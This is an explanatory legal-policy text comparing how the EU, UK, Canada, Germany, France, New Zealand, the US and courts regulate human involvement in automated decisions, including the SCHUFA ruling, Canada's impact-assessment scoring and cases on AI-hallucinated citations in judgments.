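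Article 22 applies when a decision affects someone seriously enough, and it sets a single threshold. A refused phone contract and a lost job can both count as significant, in which case the same rule covers both. A bank can't avoid the rule by proving that its software makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the GDPR's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing when it decided the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself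 an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the result, because SCHUFA would have said that it only supplied a number, and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

In 2025 the same court ruled that a customer was entitled to a meaningful explanation after a mobile phone company used an automated credit check to refuse them a €10-a-month contract. The explanation had to let the customer understand how the system had used their data, so a mathematical formula would not be enough.

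The UK inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, organizations may fully automate most significant decisions, as long as they:

- tell people about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them get a human to intervene
- let them contest it

Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change in UK law as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Stricter conditions still apply to significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For other decisions, the UK has in effect chosen to let a machine decide and to let the person affected appeal to a human.

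The Act treats the police differently. The safeguards apply only to decisions with an adverse effect, and the police can withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must have a human reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A human therefore reviews the suspect's case, but the suspect does not know about the review and so cannot take part in it.

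### Canada's four levels

In Canada's federal government, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by how serious their impact is.

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | A machine may |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | A machine may |
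| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human must |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human must |

A department finds a system's level by filling in the questionnaire described in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a maximum of 169 points, and Level III begins at 51%, or about 87 points. But questions about the impact on people, including how long it lasts and whether it is reversible, account for only 52 points, and the type of decision for another 8. A system with the worst possible score on both would have 60 points, or 36%, and would still be at Level II unless it also scored badly in areas such as its data and algorithm. The level therefore depends on both how serious the decision is and how risky the software is.

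A department's risk score also falls by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III. The reduction brings it down to 48%, which is Level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. That might be sensible if the safeguards prevent more mistakes than an official would, but the questionnaire doesn't test whether they do.

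More strangely, departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that doesn't know whether its system's decisions are reversible therefore gets a lower risk score than one that knows they aren't. Departments must publish the final results, so outsiders at least have a chance to object.

### The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act

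Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Although the article is often described as requiring a human in the loop, it requires people to approve each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing or border control if the law considers this disproportionate.

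The Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. On 29 June the Council of the EU adopted amendments that postpone them to 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, also recommends stronger oversight where the risk is higher. It adds in its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026) that the effect of oversight depends heavily on how an organization designs and carries it out. The mammography experiments support this. Warning radiologists about automation bias, which is roughly what Article 14 requires, may do little if they have no other way to notice that a suggestion is wrong.

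### Decisions that involve discretion

German law uses a test closer to one of complexity. Section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Germany's administrative procedure act, lets an agency issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the official has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion is a choice of what to do once the facts are clear, such as how large a fine to impose. A margin of judgment is leeway in deciding whether a vague condition applies, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

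The test can be strict even in small matters. Germany planned to automate both the registration of drone operators and the fee notices. According to a Bundestag document, agencies could not yet automate the notices because the fee regulation set a range instead of a fixed price, so an official had to choose an amount within it. Replacing the range with a single figure would remove this obstacle, because the government would then have made the choice once and in public, instead of leaving it to an official in each case. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows public broadcasters to automate notices about the household broadcasting fee on the same condition.

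The rule requires a person to decide when the law leaves a choice open, but not when the law settles everything, because the person would then only repeat the calculation. It also stops an agency from quietly replacing its discretion with a vendor's formula.

Discretion is an imperfect measure of complexity, though. A pension calculation can involve dozens of conditions and no discretion. The test also doesn't measure how serious a decision is, since a decision the official had no choice about can still ruin somebody financially. A rigid rule like the averaging in Robodebt would raise no concern under this test, because it left nothing to decide.

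German tax law allows tax offices to assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. One such reason is that the taxpayer has filled in a box on the form for facts that don't fit elsewhere. The taxpayer can therefore bring in an official before the decision, without an appeal, by explaining what is unusual. This adds little work in ordinary cases, where people leave the box empty. However, it helps only people who realize that their case is unusual, and somebody could also fill in the box just to avoid the machine. German social security law similarly allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

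In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public bodies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, because the law included safeguards. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. The person must be able to appeal, and the agency can't rely solely on the algorithm when it answers the appeal. The algorithm also can't use sensitive data.

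The Council then added its own condition that an agency must control its system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system reached the result. An agency therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules unless the agency checks and approves the changes.

The French rule still allows an agency to train a machine-learning model, test it, approve that version and use it until the next review. But the agency breaks the rule if that model is too complicated to explain. That requirement would exclude many of the most accurate systems, including the kind that the British citizens' juries preferred for medical decisions but not for criminal justice.

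### Rules that count the people affected

Few laws use frequency as a test, but some take account of the number of people a system could harm. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which government agencies have been able to sign since 2020, uses a risk matrix in which an agency estimates the likelihood and impact of unintended harm. The impact is high if the harm would be widespread, serious, or both, so an error that slightly harms a million people can receive the same rating as one that severely harms a few. The agency must apply the charter's commitments if the overall risk is high, should apply them if it is moderate, and could apply them if it is low.

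The charter doesn't require a human to decide high-risk cases. Agencies promise to explain what part people play in decisions, name a public contact, and provide a way to challenge a result. They also promise to consult the people affected and check regularly for unintended consequences.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers, among other things, how social media companies remove posts, which they do far too often for a person to judge every one. The companies may use software for the first decision, but if a user complains, qualified staff must supervise the response, and software alone can't decide it. Small companies are exempt from this complaint rule. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must also assess the risks their systems create for society and pay for an independent audit every year.

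Under the AI Act, the European Commission considers how many people a system could harm, among other factors, before adding a new use to the high-risk list. Canada's Secretariat suggests reassessing systems more often if they handle large volumes or affect many clients.

Where these rules address scale, they mainly require audits, assessments and consultation rather than a human in each case. This fits what the formulas implied about frequency. The worry about correlated errors therefore has some support in law, although no rule mentioned here limits how many decisions a single system may make.

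### Judges and arbitrators

Courts have been much stricter about their own work. In *FJL v TGO*, a divorced father in Johannesburg wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ruled that the children should stay and later refused him permission to appeal. On a further urgent appeal, lawyers for both sides agreed that one of the acting judge's judgments contained 11 discrepancies, including citations that led to unrelated cases, quotations from the wrong judgment and a case that did not exist.

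In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), all three appeal judges thought that the order keeping the children at their school was correct. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Opperman, made no finding that the acting judge had used it, but wrote that she would not have hesitated to find a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair public hearing before a court if "the true decision maker was a machine". Her statement is not a binding rule, because she was writing only for herself and about facts that nobody had established.

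Her view is still a clear example of valuing human participation apart from accuracy. She agreed with the order, but would have found that the father had lost something if a machine had produced that same order. She also gave reasons that do relate to accuracy, such as the need for others to be able to find and check the cases a judge relies on. An AI system that cited only real cases would meet that concern, but she still wouldn't consider it a court.

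The Superior Court of Quebec set aside an arbitrator's decision partly on this principle in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). An organization representing care homes had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. After a half-day hearing at which both sides spoke, the arbitrator rejected the claim because it was years late, but his written decision relied on cases and legal commentary that did not exist. The judgment explains that a judge reviewing an arbitrator's award can ask whether the arbitrator followed the proper procedure but not whether the award is right, and that even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award stands.

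The court found that he hadn't, because he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (ruling quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. Sookman (2026) traces the reasoning to the maxim "he who decides must hear", meaning that people are truly heard only if the person who listens also decides. A hearing would fail that test if the official who listened then signed a machine's decision.

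The false citations mattered because they were central to the award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the court did not think every award with wrong citations or help from AI had to be set aside. India's Supreme Court went further in July 2026, in a case that Justice Opperman quotes. It said courts must set aside any decision that relied even slightly on precedents an AI had invented, whether or not they affected the result, but it left judges free to use AI properly.

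Courts had faced a similar question about human assistants. In 1999, the lawyer Dario Milo drafted an arbitrator's award as a trainee, and the losing company tried to overturn it. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that Milo could help and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment (Milo, 2026, *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*). Milo thinks companies could likewise agree to give AI a larger role in an arbitration, as they already can with the American Arbitration Association's service. People facing a criminal charge or the loss of a benefit don't have comparable freedom to choose who decides their case, which is a good reason for stricter rules in public courts.

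In August 2026, a US federal court dismissed a lawsuit by a man who alleged that a Nevada judge had relied "wholly" on AI to decide his case. Judges have absolute immunity for judicial acts, including issuing rulings, so he couldn't sue her personally. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, adds that nothing in the decision suggests she had used AI at all. The ruling doesn't give judges permission to hand cases to machines, and a litigant could still raise that issue on appeal. But it does weaken the idea that a human decider always gives people someone to hold responsible. The company behind the eye-screening system accepts liability for its diagnoses, while a judge doesn't have to compensate the victim of even a terrible mistake.

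### Weapons and nuclear launch

The main American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each target, even for lethal force. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in the version issued in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to switch on a weapon that then selects targets itself.

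Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks, where a person would be too slow to respond to every incoming missile. The reasoning is similar to that for collision avoidance, except that a weapon's target has no say in the rule or in how it is applied in a particular case.

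The directive is department policy, not an act of Congress, so a defense secretary can rewrite it. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The commitment is worded more firmly for nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. This was a political statement with no treaty, inspection or penalty behind it, and neither country could easily check how the other's systems work. In December 2024, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

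The gravity and complexity of a launch decision both favor a human, and such decisions are so rare that no machine could build up a record. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about how to weigh accuracy against participation when they conflict. It also keeps the decision with a human without ensuring much participation, since an American president can order a launch without asking Congress or anybody else. Nor does it cover the warning the president receives. If software reports incoming missiles and the president has a few minutes to respond, the software may influence the outcome more than the rule suggests.

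### When a nominal human avoids the rule

Many of these rules apply only to decisions made without human involvement, or without meaningful human involvement. An organization can therefore avoid a rule by adding a person to the process, which may be cheaper than complying. How easy this is depends on the rule's wording.

| Rule | What takes a system outside it |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human who makes a real contribution and doesn't draw strongly on the machine's score |
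| UK rules for most organizations | "Meaningful human involvement" |
| UK rules for intelligence services | An opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision |
| California's privacy rules | Enough human involvement that the tool doesn't replace or substantially replace human decision-making |
| US federal policy on high-impact AI | The output is not "a principal basis" for the decision |
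| Canada's directive | Nothing; it also covers tools that only support a human decision |

The UK's rule for its intelligence services is the weakest, because an opportunity for human involvement counts even if nobody ever uses it. For other organizations, ministers can define meaningful human involvement by regulation, with Parliament's approval. California's privacy agency approved its rules in July 2025, according to Mondaq (2025). An earlier draft had also covered tools that substantially help a human to decide.

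In September 2026 a dispute over the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) showed how much a rule's wording can matter. A memorandum from the White House budget office in April 2025 requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including an assessment of effects on civil rights, staff training, a chance to appeal, and a way for the public to comment. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. DHS declared that several of its tools were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that tools of their kind are. It said its staff did not fully rely on the output.

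Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a loophole. One of the tools is a border surveillance tower that detects moving objects, identifies which are probably people and alerts agents. DHS argues that the tower "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

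Froude works for an advocacy group and was writing an opinion piece, but the memorandum's wording supports the objection. It refers to "a" principal basis, so an output can qualify even if an agent also considers other things. Froude's broader claim, that people can't review an output without being influenced by it, would make the category too broad. A weather forecast influences a pilot, and if any influence were enough, almost every tool would be high-impact. An agent who receives an alert can also look at the image and see a cow. Checking would be much harder if a tool ranked people by how likely they were to be deportable, because the agent would have nothing obvious to compare the ranking with.

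SCHUFA made much the same argument as DHS and lost. The legal tests aren't very different, since a score that a lender "draws strongly" on is probably a principal basis for its decision. But who applies a test may matter as much as its wording. An applicant could take SCHUFA to court, while DHS classifies its own tools, and its chief AI officer can waive the safeguards even for tools it classifies as high-impact.

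Canada avoids the problem by covering both kinds of system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by adding a token reviewer. This broad scope also means that departments have to fill in the questionnaire for some fairly harmless tools.

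Regulators elsewhere have tried to define a real review. Under European guidelines, human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", according to Sourcepoint. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance under which reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This guidance would have helped the Dutch officials who saw a high fraud score without any explanation.

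A regulator could also judge whether human involvement is meaningful by comparing a tool's error rate with how often officials depart from its recommendations. Suppose an audit finds that the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and officials depart from its recommendation in 0.1%. Even if every departure corrected an error, officials would be catching only one error in 50, and it would be hard to call their involvement meaningful. A low override rate isn't enough by itself to show this, because officials should seldom overrule a tool that is nearly always right.

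Another approach is to regulate the official's reliance on the machine. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026; not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision) points out that the UK's new safeguards no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influences the result. He argues that an older duty fills the gap, because officials must take reasonable steps to get the information they need. In the *Tameside* case in the 1970s, a minister ordered a council to go ahead with a school reform because he doubted that it could select pupils for its grammar schools in time. The House of Lords ruled against him because he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without the teachers who were refusing to help.

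Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. This duty would be useful because the agency could test a tool once and give the results to everybody who uses it. But British courts leave most of the choice about what to investigate to the agency. They step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, so an agency with only a thin report from the vendor might well win. People also need to know that a machine was involved before they can complain about it, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that they often don't.

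### How much agreement between laws proves

Laws are good evidence of what governments and courts have been willing to accept. They are more informative than survey answers about hypothetical systems because somebody has to administer them. Governments and courts accept machines that decide routine matters with fixed criteria, and machines that make a first decision a person can reconsider. They resist machines that act as judges or order a nuclear launch.

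But fewer countries may have considered the question independently than the number with similar rules suggests. In 1978 France banned courts from basing assessments of a person's behavior on automated profiling. The EU adopted a broader rule in a 1995 directive and later made it Article 22 of the GDPR, which the UK inherited. Dozens of laws may therefore repeat one early judgment, so their agreement is much weaker evidence for that judgment than if each country had reached it independently.

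The laws also change for reasons unrelated to whether people or machines make better decisions. The British government loosened its rule largely to help the economy, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties largely because technical standards weren't ready. The human rights committee called the British law on AI "patchy and confused". The rules also don't consistently give humans a larger role in more serious decisions. International aviation rules require pilots to obey a collision-avoidance system in an emergency that could kill hundreds of people, while Article 22 may give someone a right to human intervention in a decision about a phone contract.

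None of the rules that require a human also require evidence that the human improves the result. Green's proposal would add that requirement. Canada's directive requires departments to test their systems for bias and monitor the outcomes, but not to compare the systems with the officials they replace. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts at least consider how many mistakes a further safeguard would prevent, whereas most of the newer rules simply require the safeguard.

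Whether a requirement for a human still serves its purpose depends on why legislators wanted it. If they thought machines made too many mistakes, a rule from 1995 or 2016 may now cause the errors it was meant to prevent in tasks where machines have become more accurate than people. If they thought people deserve a hearing from somebody who can understand them and change the result, that reason holds however accurate machines become. The GDPR's preamble mentions both the need to reduce errors and the right to express a point of view, but doesn't specify which should prevail when a human reviewer makes the decision less accurate.
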